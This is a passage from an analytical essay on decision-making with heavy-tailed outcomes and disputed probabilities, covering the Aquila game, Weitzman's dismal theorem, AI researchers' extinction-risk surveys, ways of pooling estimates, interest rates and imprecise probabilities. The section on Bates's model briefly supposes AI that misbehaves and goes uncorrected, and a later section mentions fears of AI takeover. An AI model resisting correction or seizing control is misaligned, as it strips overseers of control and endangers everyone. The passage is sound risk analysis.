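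Wilkinson's main argument uses a model of the distant future. It starts at a time so remote, perhaps a thousand or a billion years away, that we have no specific evidence about what happens afterward. Life might survive until then and spread to many separate places, which he calls clusters. The accelerating expansion of the universe eventually carries the clusters so far apart that they cannot affect one another, so a single disaster can no longer end all life. In a given period, each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as high a chance of founding a new one. The total value is proportional to the number of cluster-years, which is the sum of the years each cluster lasts. For simplicity, he assumes that the average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad, and by the same amount.

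He replaces the resulting distribution with a simpler one that he calls the Aquila game:

p(v) = a/(b + |v|^1.5)

Here a and b are positive constants. The tails are heavier than those of the Cauchy distribution. The probability of exceeding v falls roughly as 1/√v, so quadrupling v only halves it. The expected gain and expected loss are both infinite.

The result depends heavily on how fast clusters multiply. If each cluster dies at a rate of 0.3% a year and founds new ones at 0.2% a year, the expected total is 1/(0.003 − 0.002), or 1,000 cluster-years for each cluster at the start. The total grows without limit as the two rates approach each other. When they are equal, which is the case the Aquila game represents, life always dies out eventually but the expected total is infinite. If clusters multiply faster than they die, life may never end and the total may be infinite, but Wilkinson sets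 aside outcomes of this kind. The argument doesn't need the rates to be exactly equal, which would be a strange coincidence. The expected total is also infinite if we are unsure of the rates and spread our probability smoothly over differences between them all the way down to zero.

Wilkinson answers three objections to the model. The first two are that growth might be impossible to sustain forever and that some physical event might destroy all clusters at once. He replies that endless growth might be possible and such events might be impossible, and that he needs only some small probability that the model is right. The third objection is that good futures may be more likely than bad ones, since people generally try to make their descendants happy. He replies that this only makes the game lopsided, and the lopsided game has no expected value either.

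The reply about growth matters most and is the easiest to resist. If we are certain that the value of the future has some limit, however large, then its expected value is defined. Wilkinson would call that certainty overconfident. But he accepts that we may assign the Pasadena game a probability of zero, because we needn't take every possible distribution seriously, and a critic could treat limitless growth the same way. The dispute is therefore about when it is reasonable to assign a probability of exactly zero, which astronomy alone can't settle.

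### Extending expected value theory

Wilkinson next looks for a theory that agrees with expected value theory wherever an expected value exists and still gives answers where none exists. He tests the candidates on five choices. The first four are which of two breakfast cereals to eat when neither has a known effect on the future, whether to save a child's life today, whether to campaign for institutions that make a good future more likely, and whether to reduce the risk of human extinction. The fifth combines several of these effects.

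In 2008, Colyvan proposed comparing options directly instead of valuing each one separately. In the stronger form that Wilkinson tests, we match the median result of one option with the median of the other, the top 1% with the top 1%, and so on, then average the differences. If saving a child improves every possible future by the same amount, the average difference is that amount, so saving the child is better. But this method fails when an action changes the probability of survival. Comparing the Aquila game with a guaranteed outcome of zero requires averaging the game's own outcomes, which have no average.

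Also in 2008, Easwaran suggested using the average result that a very long series of plays would almost certainly approach. For the Pasadena game, this is 0.69. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) objects that such an average may be a very poor measure of what a single play is worth. The Aquila game has no such average, because its average result doesn't approach any fixed value as the number of plays grows.

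Wilkinson himself proposes removing the same *probability* from both ends of the distribution. We leave out the best 1% and the worst 1% of outcomes and add up the rest, weighted by their probabilities, then do the same with 0.1%, 0.01%, and so on. If the results approach a limit, he calls that limit the option's invariant value. The invariant value is zero for both the Cauchy distribution and the Aquila game. The rule excludes cutoffs like −A and +2A, because an outcome below −A is about twice as likely in the Cauchy distribution as one above +2A. For the harder choices, Wilkinson applies the same procedure to the differences between matched outcomes, which Colyvan's method also uses.

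| Choice | Colyvan's method | Easwaran's 2008 method | Wilkinson's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cereals | Equally good | No answer | Equally good |
| Save a child today | Save | No answer | Save |
| Make a good future more likely | Campaign | No answer | Campaign |
| Reduce the risk of extinction | No answer | No answer | Depends on whether good or bad futures are likelier |
| Several effects at once | No answer | No answer | An answer in each case |

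In the 2022 version, he claimed that no existing theory could handle such choices. In the published paper, he withdraws that claim and says that a 2014 theory by Easwaran handles the first three, and that Meacham's 2019 extension of it handles the other two.

Wilkinson's rule removes equal probabilities from both ends of a gamble, but a rule could instead remove twice as much from one end as from the other. Wilkinson replies that only his rule always gives a symmetrical gamble the value at its centre. That is true, but it means the theory assumes that a gamble symmetrical around zero is worth zero, so it gives no new reason to accept this to someone who doubted it for the Cauchy distribution. The theory also violates Independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Wilkinson points to a proof that any theory that kept Independence here would violate some other very plausible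 condition.

On this view, reducing the risk of extinction is worth nothing if good and bad futures are exactly balanced. If bad futures are slightly more likely, extinction is the better outcome. If good futures are even slightly more likely, any reduction in the risk is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive today, so a technology whose only benefit was longer lives for the present generation would have a break-even risk of zero. The theories of Easwaran (2014) and Meacham also give absolute priority to tiny changes in the probability of a vast future, which many people would consider an objection to all these theories.

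The alternative is to give very large gains and losses less weight than their size implies. Wilkinson illustrates this with the square root of an outcome's value, but that is not enough for the Aquila game, because the square roots still have tails as heavy as the Cauchy distribution's. Cube roots would work, but they would also change ordinary decisions. A person who used them would rather take an even chance of losing 1,000 lives than lose 500 for certain, since half the cube root of 1,000 is 5 and the cube root of 500 is 7.9. Wilkinson sees the need for such weights as a possible argument for departing from expected value, though he prefers to extend the theory.

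### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists found a similar problem when studying climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the "dismal theorem", that the expected harm from a catastrophe can be infinite even after researchers have collected a lot of evidence.

The theorem concerns consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change. It needs three assumptions:

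- People do not know how widely future growth in consumption could vary, and have to estimate it from a finite number of observations. Before seeing them, they give some probability to every degree of variation, however large.
- An additional unit of consumption becomes worth more and more, without limit, as consumption approaches zero.
- Nothing stops consumption from falling arbitrarily close to zero.

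If growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, extreme collapses are so improbable that they hardly matter. When the spread is uncertain, we have to average over many bell curves, including very wide ones, and the result has heavy tails. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as a bell curve's.

If consumption falls by a factor of eˣ, x measures the depth of the collapse. In Weitzman's model, the probability density of a very deep collapse falls as a power of x, while the value of an additional unit of consumption rises exponentially. If the power is 10 and relative risk aversion (γ) is 2, going from x = 10 to x = 20 makes a collapse about 1,000 times less likely but an additional unit of consumption about 500 million times more valuable, so deeper collapses contribute more to the average.

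In the theorem, the expected value of one more unit of future consumption is infinite, which implies that people today should give up almost everything to guarantee a little more consumption later. When γ is above 1, the expected utility of the future is minus infinity.

Jones uses the same kind of utility function for AI without running into this problem. With γ = 2, a year of life in his model is worth 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's, and this falls without limit as c approaches zero. But his catastrophe is immediate death, which he values at zero, so he never uses the part of the curve near c = 0 that produces Weitzman's result.

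To show that such collapses were worth taking seriously, Weitzman combined 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for gases released by thawing soils, he estimated about a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and about a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude and argued that their crudeness was part of the problem, since nobody has data on a world that hot.

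### The replies of Nordhaus and Pindyck

Nordhaus (2010) argues in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the second assumption leads to absurd choices. Suppose $10 trillion would deflect an asteroid that might reduce everyone's consumption to zero. Under Weitzman's utility function, society should pay even if the probability of impact were 10 to the power −1,000,000. In practice, societies tolerate tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

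Nordhaus also disputes the evidence for tails this heavy. Weitzman had averaged the temperatures that the 22 studies gave a 5% chance of exceeding. Nordhaus points out that combining studies with partly independent evidence should give a narrower range than this average implies. He also infers from Antarctic ice cores that a doubling of carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of argument and answered that a limit on temperature does not limit the damage, because nobody knows how such temperatures would affect welfare.

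Nordhaus therefore looks at economic collapses directly, using output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The declines follow a Pareto tail with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for the very worst. He concludes that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would require a γ of at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. That threshold appears to be too high by one, because his exponents describe the probability of a decline at least as large as a given size, and for that measure the expected value of an additional unit of consumption becomes infinite once γ reaches the exponent itself. For the worst collapses, a γ of about 2.4 would therefore be enough (the standard error of the estimated exponent is 0.75), which is not far above the value of 2 that Weitzman uses. The sample also contains no worldwide catastrophe, so it provides little evidence about the part of the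 tail in dispute.

His strongest point is that the dismal theorem includes no policies, and an infinite expected loss isn't by itself a reason to take any particular action. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they would make the expected loss infinite under every policy and so wouldn't affect which one to choose. The choice depends on the difference between the options, as in Colyvan's method.

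Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the distribution of climate damage may well have heavy tails, but denies that an additional unit of consumption can become infinitely valuable. Without that assumption, there is no longer a reason to sacrifice what he describes as close to 100% of GDP to reduce emissions. He adds that a thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. For example, suppose an additional unit of consumption can never be worth more than 100 times what it is today. Under a thin-tailed forecast with a 10% chance of reaching that limit, and no change otherwise, its expected value is 10.9 times today's. Under a heavy-tailed forecast with a 2% chance, it is only about 3 times today's, because the limit applies however terrible the worst cases are.

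In a later article, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his model than to their particular form.

### What a limit repairs

If utility has both an upper and a lower limit, every gamble has an expected utility, because an average can't lie outside the range of the values averaged. The continuity axiom also supports a limit. Under that axiom, some lottery between nothing and the St Petersburg game must be exactly as good as a prize of 10. But if the game has infinite value, so does any chance of playing it, and no such lottery exists. Anyone whose utility had no upper limit would face the same problem if the prizes were amounts of utility instead of money.

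Weitzman supplies the limit by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die, and derives that minimum from how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. He shows that the expected value of additional consumption is then finite but can be made as large as we like by valuing survival more highly. The table uses his formula with γ = 2 to calculate what share of its consumption a society should give up to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The 83% figure is his own example.

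| Value of survival, as a multiple of consumption | Minimum consumption (today = 1) | Share of consumption worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% |

A value of 100 roughly matches estimates for one person's life. Weitzman thinks the value for civilisation should be much higher, but nobody knows how much. The result is now finite, but the recommendation still ranges from a modest tax to near-total sacrifice, depending on the value chosen.

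Capping the utility of saving lives causes the same difficulty. Suppose that saving N billion lives has a utility of N/(N + 10), which never exceeds 1. Saving 10 billion lives for certain is then worth 0.5, slightly more than an even chance of saving a trillion, which is worth 0.495. If we replace the 10 in the formula with 100, the gamble is worth 0.45 and the certain option only 0.09. Both formulas have the same upper limit and give every gamble an expected utility, but they rank these two options differently. Both are compatible with Additivity, because saving more lives always counts as better, but they depart from expected value theory, because the trillionth life adds much less utility than the first.

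A limit on the outcomes themselves, such as the amount of matter and energy any civilisation could reach, is less arbitrary because we can use evidence to set it. Nordhaus suggests a way to find out how precise the limit needs to be. He imagines officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build. They first ignore earthquakes rarer than one in 100 years, then only those rarer than one in 1,000, and so on. If the safe distance settles at about 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes don't matter. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance until someone sets a limit.

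The same test works for a technology with heavy-tailed gains and losses. In the running example with the Pareto-distributed gain, we can cap the gain at different levels while keeping the risk at 10%. A cap of 1,000 gives an expected value of about −51, and a cap of a million gives about −26. Even a cap of a trillion gives −6, so the expected value is near zero only for someone who treats gains of that size as real possibilities.

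## When the probability itself is disputed or unknown

The running example gives catastrophe a probability of exactly 10%, but nobody can supply a figure like that for AI. AI researchers' answers to the same question about extinction risk range from 0% to 100%, so we have to decide how to handle the disagreement before we can calculate an expected value.

### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

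The researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) gives quartiles of 1% and 25%. In the 2023 round, 1,321 researchers answered the same question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

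The table puts these answers into the running example, with a gain of 100 and a loss of 900.

| Survey | Median risk | Expected value at the median | Mean risk | Expected value at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5% | +50 | 16.2% | −62 |
| December 2024 | 10% | 0 | 18.3% | −83 |

The result of zero is a coincidence, because the gain and loss are only illustrative. But the gap between the median and the mean is real, and it comes from a minority of researchers with very high estimates.

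Many researchers take both extremes seriously. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* (Grace et al., 2025) reports the results of a 2023 survey. Among respondents who thought good outcomes of very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

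These answers are overall risks, while the p in our formula is the risk *if* people use the technology. A reader of Hanania's article commented that some optimistic forecasters surely expect a ban or other serious limits. A researcher who answers 10% but sees only a 50% chance that anyone builds AI capable of causing a catastrophe puts the risk at 20% if someone builds it.

Individual estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ in their time frames and conditions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

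The meaning of "catastrophe" also varies. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Harm counted as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Multiplying those probabilities by a loss of 900, which stands for extinction, would greatly exaggerate the danger.

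Estimates also depend on who is asked. IDM cites an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Kauk notes that in work of this kind, specialists and people with a strong forecasting record differ by a factor of about ten. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average of 50.5%, on a slightly different question, among people at a public event at Harvard before it began. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. AI Impacts' sample may lean in a different direction, since the leading AI companies now publish less and their staff are probably underrepresented.

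Researchers also don't seem to derive their answers from one consistent set of beliefs. In the December 2024 survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. Different definitions may explain some of the 56-year gap, but probably not all of it. An answer of 10% to the extinction question is therefore only a rough indication of concern.

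The survey answers are also getting old. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), people who fear an AI takeover used to expect it in perhaps a decade and now worry about the next few years. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster. In a newer survey described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI. The surveys differ, so we can't infer from them how many researchers changed their minds.

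### Combining estimates into one number

Suppose three experts put the risk at 1%, 10% and 60%. Their simple average is 23.7%. Another method uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 3/2. If we multiply these and take the cube root, we get their geometric mean, 0.119, which corresponds to a probability of 10.6%.

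| Method | Combined risk | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 23.7% | −137 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 10.6% | −6 |
| Median | 10% | 0 |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 8.4% | +16 |

The experts, the gain and the loss are the same in every row, but the technology is much worse than the baseline in the first row and better in the last.

We can reject the geometric mean of the probabilities because it gives inconsistent results. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 8.4% and the chance of avoiding it at 70.9%, which add up to only 79.3%. The geometric mean of the odds doesn't have this problem.

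The argument for the simple average is that it treats the disagreement as uncertainty about which expert is right. If each expert has a one-third chance of being right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of 1%, 10% and 60%, or 23.7%. Calculating the expected value separately for each expert gives +90, 0 and −500, which again average −137.

The argument for the geometric mean of the odds is that it gives the same result whether we combine the experts' estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if the technology would cause a catastrophe as if it wouldn't. The result doubles every expert's odds, which also doubles their geometric mean, so we get 19.2% in either order. The simple average gives 31.7% if the experts revise their estimates first and 38.3% if we combine them first.

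Someone who prefers the simple average can reply that the test should also change how much we trust each expert. The expert who said 60% gave the result a higher probability, so that expert deserves more weight afterwards. If we adjust the weights this way, both orders give 38.3%.

The geometric mean has a worse problem: one very confident optimist can outweigh everybody else. If the first expert lowers the estimate from 1% to one in a million, the combined risk falls from 10.6% to 0.5% and the expected value rises to +95, even though the other two still say 10% and 60%. The same change barely moves the simple average. An answer of exactly 0% would bring the geometric mean to zero whatever the others answered, and in the 2023 survey roughly one researcher in twenty or more gave an answer at or very near 0%. We would have to replace the zeros with some small number before using this method,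 and our choice could decide the result.

Which method is better depends on why the experts disagree. If they have separate evidence, even the geometric mean may not be extreme enough. If two experts both started at 50% and independent evidence brought each down to 10%, their combined evidence supports about 1.2%. But AI researchers mostly have access to the same evidence and disagree about what it implies, which is closer to the case where one line of reasoning is right and we don't know which. The geometric mean often does well on short-term questions where we can later check the forecasts, but that record is weak support here because nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way.

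 The simple average is therefore the better starting point, with less weight for anyone whose answer looks careless.

Estimates that depend on one another should also get less weight. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. This close agreement may reflect shared sources, since the models learned from human writing, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Adding these 241 answers to the researchers' own would count many of the same opinions twice.

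### Being unsure about a probability

One person can also be unsure what the risk is. Suppose you think it is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Your overall probability of catastrophe is then 10%, and the expected value is the average of +90 and −90, which is zero. You would get the same answer if you were certain that the risk was 10%. Expected value falls in a straight line as the risk rises, so if you are making a single choice and can't learn more beforehand, only the mean risk matters.

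This is the main difficulty with Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, which estimates the risk at 1.6%. Bates used a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which a catastrophe requires six steps, such as strong incentives to build powerful AI and a failure to correct it once it misbehaves. In a survey, 42 people gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the six average answers gives 18.7%.

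Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each one picked a random respondent's answer for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. A single low answer can make the total small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and the sixth step can't raise that, even at 100%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The 1.6% figure is the geometric mean of all the results.

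In the running example, a risk of 1.6% makes the expected value +84, and a risk of 18.7% makes it −87. For a single decision, 18.7% is the right figure, because if we drew 1,000 worlds from the simulation, we should expect catastrophe in about 187 of them, not 16. Low-risk worlds are more common, but most of the catastrophes occur in high-risk worlds.

Bates supports the method with a story in which God flips a coin to decide whether to create ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but Bates is right that seeing no aliens would be no surprise, because the average *number* of civilisations is different from the *probability* of seeing any. With AI, however, we are averaging probabilities, so the mean is the right figure to use in the decision.

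The simulation may understate the mean because it draws the probability of each step separately, and someone who is pessimistic about one step is probably pessimistic about others. Suppose half of the experts say 90% for each of two steps and the other half say 10% for each. Multiplying the average probabilities gives 25%, but averaging each expert's product gives 41%. Bates's respondents also estimated the total risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, somewhat above 18.7%.

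Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and puts more emphasis on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That recommendation holds despite the objection, because the spread of p matters a great deal to anyone who can learn more before choosing.

### What market prices can tell us

Market prices can't be used to estimate the probability of human extinction, though they may be a better guide than surveys for other events, because traders lose money when they are wrong. If a contract pays $1 when a certain candidate wins an election and trades at 30 cents, traders as a group behave roughly as if the candidate had a 30% chance. But a contract that paid $1 if humans went extinct would be worthless to its buyer even if extinction were almost certain, because nobody would be left to collect.

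Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Suppose a share in an AI company will pay $200 if AI succeeds, a bond will pay $100, and neither will pay anything if everyone dies, which has probability p. An investor who cares about the average payment compares 200 × (1 − p) with 100 × (1 − p), so the share is worth twice as much as the bond whether p is 1% or 60%. A high price for AI shares relative to bonds is therefore compatible with a high risk of extinction, because both prices reflect only the outcomes in which investors are paid.

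Interest rates are more informative, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, point out that people who expect to become much richer also have less reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. A standard approximation for the interest rate after inflation is

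r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ is impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, δ is the yearly risk of extinction and γ is again the number that describes how fast extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. It rises to 11% if growth jumps to 10%. But it also rises to 11% if growth stays at 2% and there is an 8% chance of extinction every year.

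A high interest rate thus doesn't show whether traders expect the best future or the worst. A low rate is more informative, because it suggests that they expect neither soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish drew that conclusion from long-term rates in 2023. The inference depends on traders having thought about the question, and those who expect extinction have little to gain from correcting the price, since they would have only a short time to spend the profit.

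Even without extinction, prices reflect more than probabilities, because a dollar is worth more to people when they are poor. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes an economy in which a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by 25%. With the model's γ of 4, an additional dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. AI shares pay well in that situation, so investors buy them as partial insurance. If such an advance has a 1% chance of happening in each period, AI shares cost about twice as much, relative to their dividends, as other shares. High prices for AI shares could therefore result from investors' fear of AI as well as their hope for it.

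The risk of extinction narrows this gap, because people can't benefit from insurance if they are dead. A small gap could therefore mean that traders think a sudden advance is unlikely, or that they think it is likely and deadly. AI agents wrote most of Chen's paper, and he warns in the preface that one result, about when households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The point about insurance doesn't depend on that result.

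### Balanced and indeterminate expected values

Some people think that no single number would be right.

 

International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, on the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He said "nobody knows how to estimate it", though he called 10% not unreasonable. If the evidence can't support one number, we might describe the probability with a range instead, which philosophers call an imprecise probability.

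If the risk could be anywhere from 2% to 30%, the expected value in the running example could be anywhere from +80 to −200. That range includes both zero and −100, and the evidence gives no reason to choose either value. The expected value is therefore indeterminate. This differs from the undefined expected value of some heavy-tailed gambles, which have no average even when we know every probability.

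Adding a small benefit shows how an indeterminate expected value differs from an expected value of zero. Suppose that using the technology brings an extra benefit of 1 whatever else happens. If we know that the risk is 10%, the expected value rises from 0 to +1, which is enough to favour using the technology. If the risk could be anything from 2% to 30%, the range of expected values shifts only slightly, to between −199 and +81, and we still can't tell whether using the technology is better. The extra benefit would have to exceed 200 to make the expected value positive throughout the range.

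The test also works for ordinary choices. Someone who can't decide between careers in law and music would probably remain undecided if the law firm added $100 to the salary. If the two careers had been exactly equally good, the extra $100 would have settled the choice. The test can mislead, because someone who hasn't thought the choice through may also ignore a small bonus.

Taking the middle of the range doesn't remove the indeterminacy, because the middle depends on how we average. Averaging the probabilities 2% and 30% gives 16% and an expected value of −60, while using the geometric mean of the odds gives 8.6% and an expected value of +14. People who defend precise probabilities reply that the ends of the range are just as arbitrary, since someone who can't defend 10% over 11% can hardly defend a limit of 2% over 3%. That is a fair criticism of any exact range, but it doesn't show which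 single number to use instead.

### Cluelessness about distant effects

The same distinction matters for effects far in the future. Lenman (2000), in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. The woman is a distant ancestor of Hitler. Such remote consequences may be far larger than any we can foresee. Lenman concludes that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, we have almost no idea which acts are right. He sees this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter.

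In Greaves's simple cases, such as helping the old lady across the road, the remote effects of helping and not helping have exactly equal expected value, so the small visible good of helping makes it the better choice.

In her complex cases, by contrast, we have some reason to think that one option's distant effects would be much better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. For example, a charity that distributes mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it may also change population size and economic growth. There are serious arguments both that those changes would be good in the long run and that they would be bad. If the resulting expected value is indeterminate, the benefit of saving the children is too small by comparison to settle the question.

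*Maximal Cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2021) compares a charity that prevents malaria with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity does far more visible good for the same money. But suppose we represent our uncertainty about the distant effects with a wide enough range of probabilities, and reject an option only when another is better across the whole range. Then we can't conclude that giving to the malaria charity is better. Mogensen regards this as a problem for people who care about the very long run and also want firm advice on where to donate.

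Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, denies that we can justifiably expect anything we do now to have more than a negligible good effect a billion years from now. He gives three arguments:

- If there is any chance that our actions have infinitely many good and bad effects, those effects swamp every finite one in the calculation.
- We can't justifiably guess which of our actions would turn out better after a billion years, and this applies even to preventing nuclear war or human extinction.
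- Even if we could guess the direction, the chance of a lasting benefit shrinks as uncertain steps accumulate. If an effect has a 99% chance of surviving each million years, its chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 23,000.

The argument about accumulating uncertainty is weakest for extinction, because extinction is permanent. But we still don't know whether the lost future would have been good. If our uncertainty about this were symmetrical, the distant future would add zero to the expected value, and we could decide based on nearer effects. If it is indeterminate, the range of possible expected values could be wide enough to outweigh the nearer effects, and we would need a separate reason to leave out the distant future.

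Ignoring the far future wouldn't make a dangerous technology's expected value zero. Extinction would still kill about eight billion people, and success could lengthen their lives. Bostrom's calculations for people alive today need no forecast for the next billion years, but they still need an estimate of the risk of extinction.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Someone who accepts a range of probabilities still has to act, and several rules can compare options without a single probability. The table shows the results for the running example, where the risk is between 2% and 30% and the baseline is worth zero.

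| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Maximality: reject an option only if another is better at every probability in the range | Both choices are allowed |
| Maximin: choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest | Refuse, because 0 is better than −200 |
| Minimax regret: choose the option that could fall least far short of the other | Refuse, because refusing could cost 80 and using could cost 200 |
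| Weighted extremes: mix the highest and lowest expected values | Use only if the highest gets more than 71% of the weight |

Maximin yields a clear choice, but that choice depends only on the most pessimistic estimate in the range. It would favor going ahead rather than refusing if other threats meant that the world without the technology had an expected value of between 0 and −250, because the low end of that range is worse than the technology's lowest value of −200.

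Maximality avoids this but often gives no advice. It can also permit half-measures that are not the best choice at any precise probability. Suppose a half-sized version of the technology has half the expected value of the full version, minus a fixed 5. At a 2% risk it is worth +35, which is worse than the full version. At 30% it is worth −105, which is worse than refusing. It is never the best of the three options, but maximality allows it because neither the full version nor refusing is better at every probability in the range. A stricter rule that allows only options that are best at some probability in the range would exclude it.

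None of these rules supports the safe uncertainty fallacy, the step from "we cannot know" to "it will be fine". That step replaces a range from +80 to −200 with its most favourable part. Maximality permits both using the technology and refusing it. The argument that we cannot know and therefore must refuse also needs a further premise, such as a reason to prefer maximin.

Elga (2010) argues in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* that probability ranges lead to bad choices when decisions come one after another. Suppose a claim's probability is somewhere between 10% and 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one immediately after the other. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

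Yet the expected value of the first bet ranges from +$12.50 to −$5, and that of the second from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality therefore allows you to refuse each bet, and maximin requires it. Under either rule, you can end up with nothing when taking both bets would have guaranteed you $5. With any precise probability, at least one of the bets has a positive expected value, so you would never refuse both.

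Defenders of ranges can answer that you should choose a plan for the whole sequence. Whatever the probability, refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, so no acceptable plan includes refusing both. Elga responds that someone who has refused the first bet must then accept the second, even though the earlier refusal doesn't change what the second bet can win or lose. That is odd, but it seems less objectionable than claiming to know a probability that the evidence doesn't support.

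The objection still matters for policy because governments rarely make all their decisions about a technology at once. A government might refuse to develop a technology because it could be dangerous, then refuse to pay for protection against a rival's version because the technology could be harmless. Each refusal may be defensible by itself, even if accepting both proposals would have been better at every probability in the range.

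## Ruin, repetition and attitudes to risk

The argument that expected value is a good guide in the long run assumes that a bad result leaves us able to play again. Tyler Cowen tested this assumption on Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

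Bankman-Fried had just said he felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to total welfare. He wanted to assume that the two Earths would never interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. He accepted the hypothetical and defended continuing to play, though he never gave a plain yes. When Cowen suggested that this would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

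### Double or nothing

In the two-outcome model, the gain and the loss are both one Earth, so the break-even risk is 50%. The actual risk is 49%, so each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Expected number of Earths | Chance that anything is left | Number of Earths if so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |
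| 20 | 1.49 | 1 in 700,000 | about 1 million |

Every additional round raises the expected value, so someone who maximises it should never stop. Yet a plan to play forever is certain to end with nothing. No plan is best, because any plan to stop after a set number of rounds could be improved by adding one more.

This paradox needs an unlimited supply of possible Earths, just as the St Petersburg game needs an unlimited bank. If the universe had room for only a million Earths, someone maximising expected value would stop after about 20 rounds. They would still be accepting a 1 in 700,000 chance of survival, so anyone who finds that absurd must have an objection that doesn't depend on the supply being unlimited.

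The game also depends on a prize that grows with the stake. Suppose the world in the running example is offered a series of technologies, each with a 9% risk of extinction and a gain of 100. The first has an expected value of +10. If it succeeds, the world has 1,000 to lose instead of 900, so the second is worth only +1. After two successes, it has 1,100 to lose, so the third is worth −8 and someone maximising expected value would decline it.

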